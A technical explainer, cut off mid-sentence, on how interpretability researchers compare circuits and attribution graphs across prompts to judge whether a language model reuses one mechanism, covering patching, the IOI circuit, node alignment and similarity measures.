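# Comparing Circuits and Attribution Graphs Across Prompts to Judge Whether One Mechanism Is Reused

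## What circuits and attribution graphs are, and what "the same mechanism" can mean

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations inside the model produce those probabilities, and they usually present their findings as graphs. A circuit is a small subgraph of the model's computation that researchers propose as the explanation for one behavior, such as choosing the right name at the end of a sentence. An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are the tokens, the outputs and the features active on that prompt, and the weights on its edges are estimates of how much one node contributes to another. A feature is a learned direction in the model's activations, often one with a meaning people can recognize.

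Both kinds of graph come from particular prompts. Rewording a prompt usually changes the graph, even when the task and the answer stay the same. Either the model has computed the answer differently, or the method has produced a different graph of the same computation.

Whether two prompts use the same mechanism matters because nobody can test a model on every input it will meet. Suppose a developer has checked a model's behavior on a thousand requests and can show that a new request uses the mechanism those tests exercised. This gives the developer a better reason to expect the same behavior than the requests' similar appearance does. If the new request uses a different mechanism, the thousand tests are weak evidence about it. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) points out that there is no prior reason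 to expect a circuit found with one prompt format to generalize, and that in the worst case another format needs a completely different circuit.

### The residual stream and the parts that use it

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and circuit research still describes them much as *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) did. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the start of the token's residual stream. Parts of each layer read from the stream, compute something and add the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore only the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added. At the end, the model converts the last token's stream into a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

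Attention heads and MLP blocks do the reading and adding. An attention head moves information between positions, taking it from the stream of one token and writing it to the stream of another. Which tokens a head attends to can be studied separately from what it copies. To set its attention, the head compares a "query" from the receiving token with a "key" from each available token, then turns the resulting scores into attention weights that sum to one. A different pair of matrices determines what the head extracts from the tokens it attends to and how it writes that to the receiving token's stream. An MLP block works within a single position. A component is one attention head or one whole MLP block, and many circuits are built from these coarse units.

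Each component adds its output to the residual stream, so the input to any component is the sum of what all earlier components wrote. Every component therefore has a possible edge to every later one, which makes the number of edges large even in a small model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in most of this work, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each. A head also reads only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so two components can write to the same stream without interfering with each other's information. A single edge can therefore carry different content on different prompts.

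### Patching and pruning

The standard example in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers score the answer by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

To find out which parts matter, researchers use activation patching, which means copying an internal activation from one run of the model into another and measuring the change in output. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. It uses a clean prompt and a corrupted one, for instance the same sentence with the second "John" changed to "Sally", so that nothing in the prompt favors either name. Researchers run the model on one prompt and save its activations. They then run it on the other, replace a chosen activation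 with the saved one, and measure how much the logit difference changes.

The direction of the copy determines what the test can establish. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run ("noising") tests whether a part is necessary to maintain the behavior. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run ("denoising") tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that the two tests can identify different parts. If component C needs input from both A and B, noising either one breaks the behavior, but denoising only one doesn't restore it. If C needs input from only one of the two, denoising either one restores the behavior, but noising only one doesn't break it, because the other input is enough.

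A patch also traces only what differs between the two prompts. If the prompts have different names but the same grammar, the experiment locates where the model represents the names. If they differ in which name is the indirect object, it locates where the model represents that name's value and position. So two researchers who corrupt the prompt differently can extract different circuits from the same model.

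Ablation is a related but blunter method. Researchers replace a part's activity with zero, an average or a value from another prompt, and see what the model does without it. Zero is the riskiest choice because it can push the network into states it never reaches in normal use.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a successful patch on a set of components establishes that intervening there is enough to shift the output on average, but not that the set is necessary or the only one that would work. This complicates comparisons between prompts, because one pathway may turn up on the first prompt and another on the second even though the model has both available on both prompts.

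Testing tens of thousands of edges by hand is impractical, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the full graph and works backward from the output. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what each edge carries with its value on a corrupted prompt. It then measures the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the resulting next-token probabilities and those of the intact model, averaged over a dataset of prompts. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If cutting an edge raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes it permanently. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges. Each decision depends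 on which edges ACDC has already removed, and in one experiment the order in which it tested the edges changed the result.

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For an edge from component u to component v, its score is

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥL

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the slope of the loss L (the task score with its sign reversed) with respect to v's input on the clean prompt. This is a straight-line guess at what patching would do, and it goes wrong wherever the loss is flat at the clean input and steep a little further on. Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP-IG, takes the slope at several points on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings and uses the average. Five points are enough in practice. A greedy search then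 assembles a circuit from the scored edges.

Faithfulness justifies studying the circuit in place of the model. It measures how closely the circuit, run with everything else ablated, reproduces the full model's output. Hanna and colleagues normalize it as (c − b′)/(b − b′), where b is the whole model's score on clean prompts, b′ is its score on corrupted prompts, and c is the circuit's score. A value of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the model. They aimed for circuits that recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges. EAP and EAP-IG circuits both share most of their nodes with circuits found by direct intervention, but the EAP-IG circuits are more faithful, so a high overlap score does not guarantee that two circuits work equally well.

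ACDC and EAP-IG, as originally used, produce one graph per task. The datasets in the EAP-IG study had between 190 and 2,000 examples. If the model handles half the examples in a dataset one way and half another, averaging over them still produces a single circuit, which may not show the split.

### Graphs for a single prompt

Attribution graphs are built from features instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. Heads and MLP blocks play many unrelated roles across ordinary text, and single neurons tend to respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore obtained features by training a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks while keeping only a few of its features active at a time. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs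 of that layer and all later ones.

A replacement model is the original model with its MLP blocks replaced by the transcoder. It only roughly copies the original. In an 18-layer test model, the version with the largest transcoder predicted the same top next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the true MLP output, and freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from the original model's run on that prompt. The local replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

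It also makes the arithmetic simple, because every direct path from one feature to another is now linear. The edge from feature s to feature t has weight aₛ · wₛₜ, where aₛ is the activity of s and wₛₜ is the sum of all the linear paths from s to t. A feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the method keeps only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. Researchers then group features that play the same role into supernodes. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the acronym, so the three become one supernode.

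Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that a replacement model can match the real model's outputs while using different mechanisms, so they check their graphs by perturbing features in the real model. A graph's estimate of how strongly one feature influences another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first, which is good, but some edges may still be misleading. Their features can also be too specific to recur across prompts. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them.

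Frozen attention is the limitation that matters most on a task like IOI. The graph records that information moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended there. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The original graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", which explains very little. The paper's extension breaks each attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one at the query position and one at the key position, and records how much each head contributes to each edge. In IOI, the model's choice between two names depends on which of them certain heads attend to, so a graph without this addition would omit the deciding step.

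ACC++, the method of Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, also produces one graph per prompt, but it keeps the original model and traces attention directly. For a head that attends strongly to some token, it finds the earlier writes that the attention depends on. Each write is a single component's output along a single direction. The method removes these writes one at a time until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed writes become the graph's edges, and the content of each edge is called a "signal". The procedure needs one forward pass and no corrupted prompts. Its graphs for IOI in GPT-2 small average 85 nodes and 154 edges.

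### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Most later studies compare their circuits to the one Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They generated sentences from 15 templates, in versions with either name first. GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of these sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They worked back from the output, using a form of patching that isolates single paths, and found 26 attention heads and a three-step algorithm: find the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name.

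In the example sentence, duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write the first one's position at the second. Induction heads get the same information indirectly. Previous-token heads in earlier layers copy information about the first "John" onto the word after it, and the induction heads attend to that word. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John", read what the duplicate-token and induction heads wrote there, and write it into the queries of the name-mover heads. This makes the name movers attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy her name to the output. The three main name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then by place in the layer.

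Two further groups of heads complicate this account. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Backup name movers contribute little until researchers ablate the regular name movers, and then they do the copying instead.

The circuit reaches 87% of the model's logit difference when every other head is replaced by its average activity on sentences with three unrelated names. It does worse on a stricter test that Wang and colleagues call completeness, which measures whether the circuit and the model degrade alike when the same heads are removed from both. For the worst sets of heads they could find, the gap between the two logit differences reached 3.09, most of the model's original logit difference. They also did not intervene on MLP blocks in the main analysis. "The IOI circuit" is thus a faithful account with known gaps, and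 a later graph may differ from it because of those gaps.

### Five senses of sameness

Someone who reports that a model used the same mechanism on two prompts could mean any of five things.

The easiest sense of "same mechanism" to establish is that the same components took part. When Nainani and colleagues extracted a circuit from IOI sentences with an extra clause that repeats the indirect object ("Mary was happy"), they recovered every component of the original circuit. Shared components are weak evidence for predicting behavior, because one head can have many unrelated functions.

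A stricter definition of "the same mechanism" also requires the same edges. The circuit for the sentences with the extra clause doesn't fully meet this definition. It has 92% edge overlap with the original because it also draws on the added tokens. Whether 92% counts as "the same" depends on the threshold one chooses.

Even an identical edge can carry different signals on different prompts. Franco and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for sentences that name the indirect object first, as in "Mary and John … John", with those for sentences that name it second. Name mover head 9.9 plays the same role in both, but the signals that direct its attention differ so much that their cosine similarity is negative, meaning they point in partly opposed directions. In the traces, several heads mark the indirect object as the second item in a pair when it comes second, whereas head 9.9 receives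 more general cues about parallel structure when it comes first. A language model wrote these descriptions, which Franco and colleagues call suggestive, but the difference in direction doesn't depend on them. Wang and colleagues had averaged over both orders, which may be why their circuit shows no such division.

The algorithm can stay the same when the components change. Knocking out all the name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads then copy the name. The three steps are the same, but different heads carry out the last one. This compares an intact model with a damaged one on the same prompts, but two prompts could differ in the same way. The problem with defining sameness by algorithm is that it depends on how finely one describes the algorithm. For example, "output the name that occurs once" covers both name orders, while "pick the second item of the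 pair" covers only one.

Finally, "the same mechanism" can mean that internal states can be swapped between prompts without changing the result. Wang and colleagues tested this with the outputs of the S-inhibition heads. Patching in outputs from sentences with a longer opening changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57, so the two sets of prompts are interchangeable for this purpose. Outputs from sentences with other names in the same places lowered it from 3.55 to 2.45. Outputs from sentences with the first two names in reverse order lowered it to −0.99, so the model now favored "John".

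The two name orders fail the criterion as stated, but a shared mechanism would also produce this failure. The S-inhibition heads pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared, and the name movers avoid that position. When this information comes from a sentence with the names reversed, it marks the wrong position. A swap can tell two mechanisms apart only if the swapped state should contain the same information in both prompts, or if the experimenter has worked out beforehand how the answer should change.

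So these two prompt types, which differ only in the order of two names, count as using the same mechanism if we compare main components or the coarse algorithm, but not if we compare signals or use the plain swap. The reverse also occurs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) had models copy sequences of common or rare tokens. ACDC returned circuits with different edges for the two kinds of sequence, but the internal states were still interchangeable.

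## Matching the nodes of two graphs and scoring their similarity

To count the components or edges that two graphs share, a researcher must know which nodes correspond. When both graphs come from one model, head 9.9 is the same component with the same weights on both prompts. Features also match if both graphs use the same transcoder, because a layer and an index number identify the same learned direction on every prompt. If the graphs come from different models or separately trained transcoders, the researcher has to build the correspondence before computing any score.

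Token positions are harder to match across prompts than layers or feature indices. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) writes each feature node of an attribution graph as (ℓ, t, k), for layer, token position and feature index. The layer and index carry over to another prompt, but position 10 may hold a name in one sentence and a noun in another. If we compared these triples directly, one extra word near the start of a prompt would make nearly every later node count as new.

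Matching nodes by feature index is exact, but it can be too strict. A transcoder often learns several features for what a person would call one concept, like the three "digital" features in the earlier acronym example, and two prompts may activate different ones. Supernodes group such near-duplicates together, but researchers define them separately for each graph and may group the same features differently.

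### Token positions and schemas

Most automated methods ignore token positions. They add up an edge's scores over all tokens, then keep or remove the edge at every token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that result. An edge that raises the logit difference by 5 at one token and lowers it by 5 at another gets a total of zero, so the method removes it although it matters at both. And an edge with an effect of 10 at a single token ranks below one with an effect of 1 at each of twelve tokens.

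They measured both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small. To detect cancellation, they ranked edges by the sum of their absolute scores over positions, which cannot cancel, and again by summing the signed scores before taking the absolute value. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas changing only the sample of prompts produced 3.9% disagreement. Replacing the sum of absolute scores with each edge's largest absolute score at any one position changed 17.5% of the top edges, against 3.6% for a change of sample. So about a sixth of the top edges depend on how scores are pooled across positions. Pooling can also hide a real difference between prompts, because an edge that works at the name in one prompt and at the verb in the other counts as shared.

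Position-aware edge attribution patching scores every edge separately at every token. It also scores the connections between tokens, by estimating how replacing the key or value vector at the earlier token, or the query vector at the later one, would change a head's output. This enlarges the graph of GPT-2 small from about 32,000 edges to an average of 593,000 on IOI prompts that name the indirect object first. The circuits are nevertheless smaller. On the task of completing a year with a later one, they reach similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer edges, because a circuit can include an edge at one token without including it at all of them.

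Averaging such scores over prompts, or comparing them between prompts, makes sense only if corresponding tokens line up. Haklay and colleagues line them up with a schema, an ordered list of labeled spans that together cover the whole prompt. All the tokens in a span count as one position. An edge e between two spans gets the score

g(e) = (1/|D|) · Σₓ Σₑ′ gₓ(e′)

where D is the set of prompts, the outer sum runs over the prompts x in D, and the inner sum runs over all the token-level edges e′ in prompt x that fall under e. Someone who wants to compare two prompts instead of averaging them can stop at the inner sum and compute it for each prompt separately.

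Counting the comma, the usual IOI sentence has 14 tokens, and "While Mary and John were waiting for the last bus home, John gave a drink to" has 17. The schema that Haklay and colleagues wrote for sentences with the indirect object first aligns the two as follows, where IO is the indirect object and S1 and S2 are the two mentions of the subject.

| Span | Shorter prompt | Tokens | Longer prompt | Tokens |
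|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | When | 1 | While | 1 |
| IO | Mary | 2 | Mary | 2 |
| and | and | 3 | and | 3 |
| S1 | John | 4 | John | 4 |
| S1+1 | went | 5 | were | 5 |
| action1 | to the store, | 6–9 | waiting for the last bus home, | 6–12 |
| S2 | John | 10 | John | 13 |
| action2 | gave a drink | 11–13 | gave a drink | 14–16 |
| to | to | 14 | to | 17 |

Matching nodes by raw token position would pair the second "John" in one prompt with "bus" in the other. An S-inhibition head's connection from the second "John" to the end of the sentence runs from token 10 to token 14 in the shorter prompt and from token 13 to token 17 in the longer one. Matching by position therefore counts this connection as two unshared edges, while the schema counts it as one shared edge from S2 (the second "John") to "to".

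Action1 matches less well because it has four tokens in one prompt and seven in the other. An edge from this span to S2 sums the token-level scores, so it can look stronger in the second prompt just because there are more scores to sum. Scores of opposite sign can also still cancel within a span. A schema therefore limits the pooling problem to long spans but doesn't remove it.

A schema also needs the same spans in the same order, so Haklay and colleagues treat IOI sentences where the indirect object comes first and those where it comes second as separate datasets. One could instead match the names by role, but GPT-2 reads from left to right, so information can pass from "Mary" to "John" only where "Mary" comes first, and some edges in one graph could not exist in the other. Putting both names into a single span would avoid this problem but would mix the two tokens that the model has to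 tell apart. No alignment of the two name orders is neutral, so the measured overlap depends partly on which one the researcher picks.

Writing schemas by hand is slow, so Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply them. For the year task, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span, and small circuits built on that schema were less faithful than those built on the human one. When they also told Claude which tokens most influenced GPT-2 small, it split the year into its first two and last two digits, as the human schema does, and the gap closed. On IOI in the larger model Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better than the human one, which was designed for GPT-2 small. A good alignment thus depends on how the particular model processes the sentence, so a schema based on a sensible reading of the sentence can still be a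 poor one.

### Matching features by meaning

A schema does not account for near-duplicate features or features that play the same role with different content. For example, a model asked "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" may activate features for Texas on the way to "Austin". If the question mentioned Oakland instead, the features would be for California. The index numbers would then differ at the step where a person would say the two computations are alike.

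Matching nodes by meaning requires labels. Researchers used to write these by hand, which took one to two hours per graph. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) use a language model, GPT-5 mini, instead. The model describes each feature from five texts that activate it and from the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named supernodes, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges equivalent groups and drops irrelevant ones. Labeling costs about 5 cents for a small graph and about 60 cents for a large one. Two other methods group features by their behavior rather than their descriptions. *ADAG* (2026) clusters features by their attribution profiles, and *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups them by their activity on related prompts.

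Patel and colleagues tested their method on Gemma-2-2B with 100 two-step questions about capitals. In 97 of the 100 graphs, it produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country. In two others it left the relevant features ungrouped, and in the last the pruned graph contained no such features. Amplifying the supernode raised the probability of the correct answer and suppressing it lowered that probability, so the groups have a causal role as well as plausible names. In a test where a model had to identify which texts activate a supernode's features, automatic groups built from the top 50 features scored 81.7%, and groups made by humans scored 81.8%.

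This makes it practical to compare hundreds of graphs by role. Someone still has to decide that "Texas" and "California" fill the same role, and several aspects of the method could make two graphs look more alike than they are. GPT-5 mini has the prompt and the model's three most likely next tokens when it groups the features, so it can infer that a question about Dallas should pass through Texas. Two prompts for one task may then get matching labels because GPT-5 mini solved them in the same way. Hiding the prompt would guard against this, but it would also remove the context that makes many labels useful. The method also ignores each feature's layer and token position and the flow of attribution between features, so a supernode that reads "Texas" from the input and one that prepares to output it could get the same name. On arithmetic, Patel and colleagues found the labels too coarse to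 capture known structure.

The opposite error can also occur, because the annotator is instructed to group features as finely as the prompt requires. On the Dallas question, for example, the neighboring Southern states might form one supernode while Texas gets its own. A question about a neighboring state would call for a different division, so the same features would fall into groups that do not match.

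### Scores for matched graphs

Once the nodes are matched, each graph is a set of items, either nodes or edges. Call the two sets A and B. The most common score is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared items divided by the number in either set:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one prompt yields a circuit of 40 edges, another yields a circuit of 60, and they share 30 edges. The union has 40 + 60 − 30 = 70 edges, so J = 30/70 ≈ 0.43.

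That figure reflects differences in both content and size. Even if the larger circuit contained every edge of the smaller one, J would be only 40/60 = 0.67. In general, the maximum J is the smaller size divided by the larger. Two circuits of 50 edges each with 30 in common would also score 0.43, but their maximum is 1.

Directed containment, the number of shared items divided by the size of one of the circuits, distinguishes these cases, while J does not. In the first example, 30/40 = 0.75 of the smaller circuit lies in the larger, and 30/60 = 0.50 of the larger lies in the smaller. For the two circuits of 50, containment is 0.60 in both directions. The first pair looks more like a common core with additions on one prompt, and the second more like two circuits that each replace part of the other.

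A "percent overlap" given without naming the measure is ambiguous for the same reason. Two sets of equal size with containment c have a Jaccard similarity of c/(2 − c). Haklay and colleagues' two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top edges, which is a containment of 0.83 but a Jaccard similarity of 0.71.

Both scores treat a decisive edge and a marginal one alike. A weighted version divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger weights:

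J_w = Σₑ min(w_A(e), w_B(e)) / Σₑ max(w_A(e), w_B(e))

An edge missing from a circuit gets weight zero there. If two circuits share one edge of weight 0.8, and each has two edges of weight 0.1 that the other lacks, they share one edge out of five, so J = 0.20, but J_w = 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. Attribution weights can be negative, and researchers often take absolute values first. This counts an edge as shared even when it supports the answer on one prompt and opposes it on the other, so comparisons between prompts should keep the sign.

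Rank correlation does without a cut-off. It puts all edges in order of importance on each prompt and compares the two orders. Spearman's version is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of edges and d is the difference between an edge's two ranks. If four edges keep their order except that the top two trade places, Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Since ranks ignore magnitudes, a change of order among thousands of edges with scores near zero can swamp the few that matter. Restricting the comparison to the top edges helps, but it brings back a cut-off. In Haklay and colleagues' test of cancellation, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.76 for the top 1% of edges and 0.88 for the top 10%, so the same pair of methods looks more or less alike depending on how far down the list one goes.

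### The overlap expected by chance

An overlap means little until one knows how much two unrelated circuits would share. Suppose that A has a items and B has b, both drawn at random from N possible items. Each item in A has a probability b/N of also being in B, so the expected number of shared items is ab/N. Putting this into the Jaccard formula gives, approximately,

J₀ = (ab/N) / (a + b − ab/N)

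Franco and colleagues count 10,296 possible edges in GPT-2 small, fewer than the usual 32,491, because they include only edges that end in an attention head and do not split them by query, key and value. With this total, circuits of 40 and 60 edges would share 40 × 60/10,296 = 0.23 edges on average by chance, with J₀ = 0.002. The 30 shared edges in the example are about 130 times the 0.23 expected by chance.

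Whole components give a much higher baseline because there are few of them. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26. Two random sets of 26 heads share 4.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8, and their expected Jaccard similarity, J₀, is 0.10. Including MLP blocks brings the total to 156 components. Two random sets of 100 would share 64 on average, and J₀ would be 0.47, which is higher than the 0.43 in the example with 30 shared edges. Jaccard scores for different kinds of item or for circuits of different sizes are therefore comparable only relative to their own baselines and ceilings.

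In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) extracted 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large, one for each fact in a set of multi-step questions, and kept 3,000 edges in each. They computed the Jaccard similarity of the components for all 19,900 pairs of circuits and, as a baseline, did the same for random sets of matching sizes. The real circuits overlapped far more than the random sets, and they interpret this as evidence of strong shared structure across facts.

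Overlap above the random baseline rules out the idea that each fact has a wholly separate circuit, but that baseline is easy to exceed. Random selection treats all components as equally likely, whereas some, such as the MLP blocks in the first layers, may appear in the circuit for almost any task. Two prompts that share only the English language would then exceed the baseline too. A stricter test would check whether the circuits for two prompts from one task overlap more than circuits of the same size from unrelated tasks.

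### Edit distance and optimal transport

Graph edit distance is the cost of the cheapest series of changes that turns one graph into the other by inserting, deleting or substituting nodes and edges. It sounds like a richer measure than counting shared edges. With matched nodes, it usually isn't. If every inserted or deleted edge costs 1 and there is nothing else to change, the cheapest route is to delete the edges found only in A and add those found only in B:

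d = |A| + |B| − 2|A ∩ B|

For the circuits of 40 and 60 edges, this gives 40 + 60 − 2 × 30 = 40 changes. Dividing by the 70 edges in the union gives 0.57, which is 1 − J. *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (2024) uses these costs to compare attention graphs with graphs of a program's structure, since both have the same nodes. *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (2025) also compares the edge sets directly when the node set is fixed.

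Edge weights don't change this. *Reforming the Mechanism* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a weighted edit distance between circuits as the sum of |w_A − w_B| over all edges, divided by the sum of the larger weight on each edge. The paper presents this as a complement to weighted Jaccard distance, 1 − J_w, but the two are equal apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, because |w_A − w_B| is the larger weight minus the smaller.

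If the nodes aren't matched in advance, computing the distance means finding the best matching. *GRAIL* (Verma, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) points out that this makes the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in reasonable time for all large graphs. Two graphs with 85 nodes each, the average for Franco and colleagues' IOI circuits, allow 85! pairings, a 129-digit number. Approximate methods exist, but they don't settle whether free matching is a good idea here. If any head can be matched to any other, two circuits with the same wiring are at distance zero even if they share no heads. They might run the same algorithm on different heads, or their wiring might match by coincidence.

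Optimal transport is a compromise between exact and free matching, and it is the third distance that Lei and colleagues use. They scale the edge weights in each circuit so that they add up to 1, treat them as amounts of material, and compute the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other:

d_OT = min Σ T(e, e′) · c(e, e′)

T(e, e′) is the amount moved from edge e in one circuit to edge e′ in the other, and c(e, e′) is the cost of moving one unit, which can depend on how far apart the edges are in layer, head or token position. If two prompts use near-duplicate features and the cost of exchanging them is 0.1, the distance is 0.1, whereas the Jaccard distance would be 1. The result is only as good as the cost function, which must specify in advance how similar any two parts are.

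Lei and colleagues also offer some evidence that these distances track behavior. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-3B on one pattern of propositional reasoning and measured how much its accuracy changed on the other patterns. Under all three distances, accuracy changed more on patterns whose circuits were closer to that of the fine-tuned pattern. Two of the three distances are identical, so only two measures agree here. The circuits were also averages over many examples of each pattern, so the result does not show that the distance between two single-prompt graphs is equally informative.

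### Clustering many graphs

With more than a few prompts, researchers compute a distance for every pair and look for groups. In average-linkage clustering, every graph starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest clusters, taking the distance between clusters P and Q to be the mean over all pairs with one graph from each:

D(P, Q) = Σ d(p, q) / (|P| · |Q|)

Suppose graphs 1 and 2 are 0.2 apart, graphs 3 and 4 are 0.3 apart, and the four distances between the two pairs are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The algorithm joins 1 with 2, then 3 with 4, and then merges the two pairs at their mean distance of 0.75. These merges form a tree, and cutting it at any height between 0.3 and 0.75 leaves two clusters.

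Franco and colleagues clustered IOI circuits by Jaccard distance, using a dataset of 3,000 prompts balanced across 15 wordings and both name orders. In GPT-2 small, the clusters follow the name order. They summarize each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the other members. Unlike an average over the cluster, this circuit was traced on an actual prompt.

The algorithm returns a tree for any set of distances, even random ones, so a cluster needs independent evidence, such as a match with templates that were not given to the algorithm. Differences in graph size alone can also produce clusters. If one template yields graphs with twice as many edges as another, every Jaccard distance between the two groups is at least 0.5, even when each small graph lies entirely inside each large one. Checking whether the larger graphs contain the smaller ones would reveal this.

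### Scores that ignore which node is which

Another way to avoid the matching problem is to compare descriptions of each graph's overall shape. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) summarizes attribution graphs by statistics such as density, the length of the longest path and the proportions of different three-node patterns. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) turns the graph for each reasoning step into a fixed-length list of structural measurements, and trains a classifier on these lists to predict whether the step is correct. Such summaries make it possible to compare graphs from any two prompts, and even from different models.

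Motif counting, a method from systems biology, works the same way. It counts how often each of the 16 patterns among three nodes occurs in a graph and compares the counts with those in randomly rewired graphs. In an informal analysis of 99 published attribution graphs in nine task categories, every graph had an excess of feedforward loops, in which one node influences another both directly and through a third. The categories' average profiles were nearly the same, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.998, although the strength of most individual patterns varied by task. Some of this similarity comes from the way the graphs are constructed, since information flows only forward and none of them can contain a cycle.

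Motif counts ignore which components a graph contains, and that matters most for judging whether a mechanism is reused. In that collection, the graph for the capital of the state containing Dallas and the graph for refusing to explain how to make a bomb are both rich in feedforward loops, but nobody would say that the model handles the two requests by one mechanism. If we replaced every head in a circuit with a different one in the same layer and kept the wiring, the motif counts would not change, while the Jaccard similarity could fall to zero. A large difference in shape may still be a reason to look closer at two prompts, but similar shapes are almost no evidence of a shared mechanism.

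Graph kernels can preserve some information about node identity. The Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel first labels each node, for example with its layer and type. In each round, it gives every node a new label that combines the node's old label with those of its neighbors. After a few rounds, it compares how often each label occurs in the two graphs. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) chose this kernel to compare circuits in image models because node overlap alone misses their structure.

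Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, tested several kernels on GPT-2 small. They corrupted IOI prompts in one of two ways, patched them, built graphs from the effects, and trained a classifier to identify the type of corruption from the graph. Accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing, with measures of overall shape based on the graph's spectrum. It rose to 76% with counts of three-node patterns, 91% with Weisfeiler-Lehman labels, and 100% with a list of which edges were present and their signs. When they randomly reassigned the edges' targets, accuracy with a weighted version of that list fell from 97% to 51%.

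The paper's own controls weaken the apparent advantage of knowing which edge is which. A classifier given only simple properties of the prompt text, such as how often each name occurred, also reached 100%. With two corruptions that had equal name counts, the text classifier dropped to 55%, while every type of graph description tested, including shape, reached 100%. The raw patching effects also reached 100% without any graph. The original ranking of the measures may therefore reflect the first pair of corruptions more than the kernels.

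In the main experiments, these graphs were also built from many prompts. Each edge is the correlation between two nodes' patching effects across those prompts, so a single prompt has no such graph. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published work that uses edit distance, graph kernels or optimal transport to match transcoder-based attribution graphs across prompts. Optimal transport would suit attribution graphs best in principle, because near-duplicate features are the main obstacle to matching them exactly, and the similarity between two features' directions could set the penalty for matching one to the other.

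## How pruning thresholds and extraction noise change the graph

Two attribution graphs for the same prompt can differ because a researcher chooses how much of the graph to keep. Circuits extracted from a dataset also vary with the sample of prompts and with errors in the estimated scores. A comparison between prompts therefore includes these differences as well as any real change in the model's computation.

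### How influence pruning works

Ameisen and colleagues prune an attribution graph's nodes first, then its edges. They replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide each by the total weight entering the same node. This gives a matrix A, whose entry in row t and column s is the share of node t's input that comes directly from node s.

A node can also affect the output through other nodes. A² contains the contributions of all two-step paths, A³ those of all three-step paths, and so on. Their sum has a simple form:

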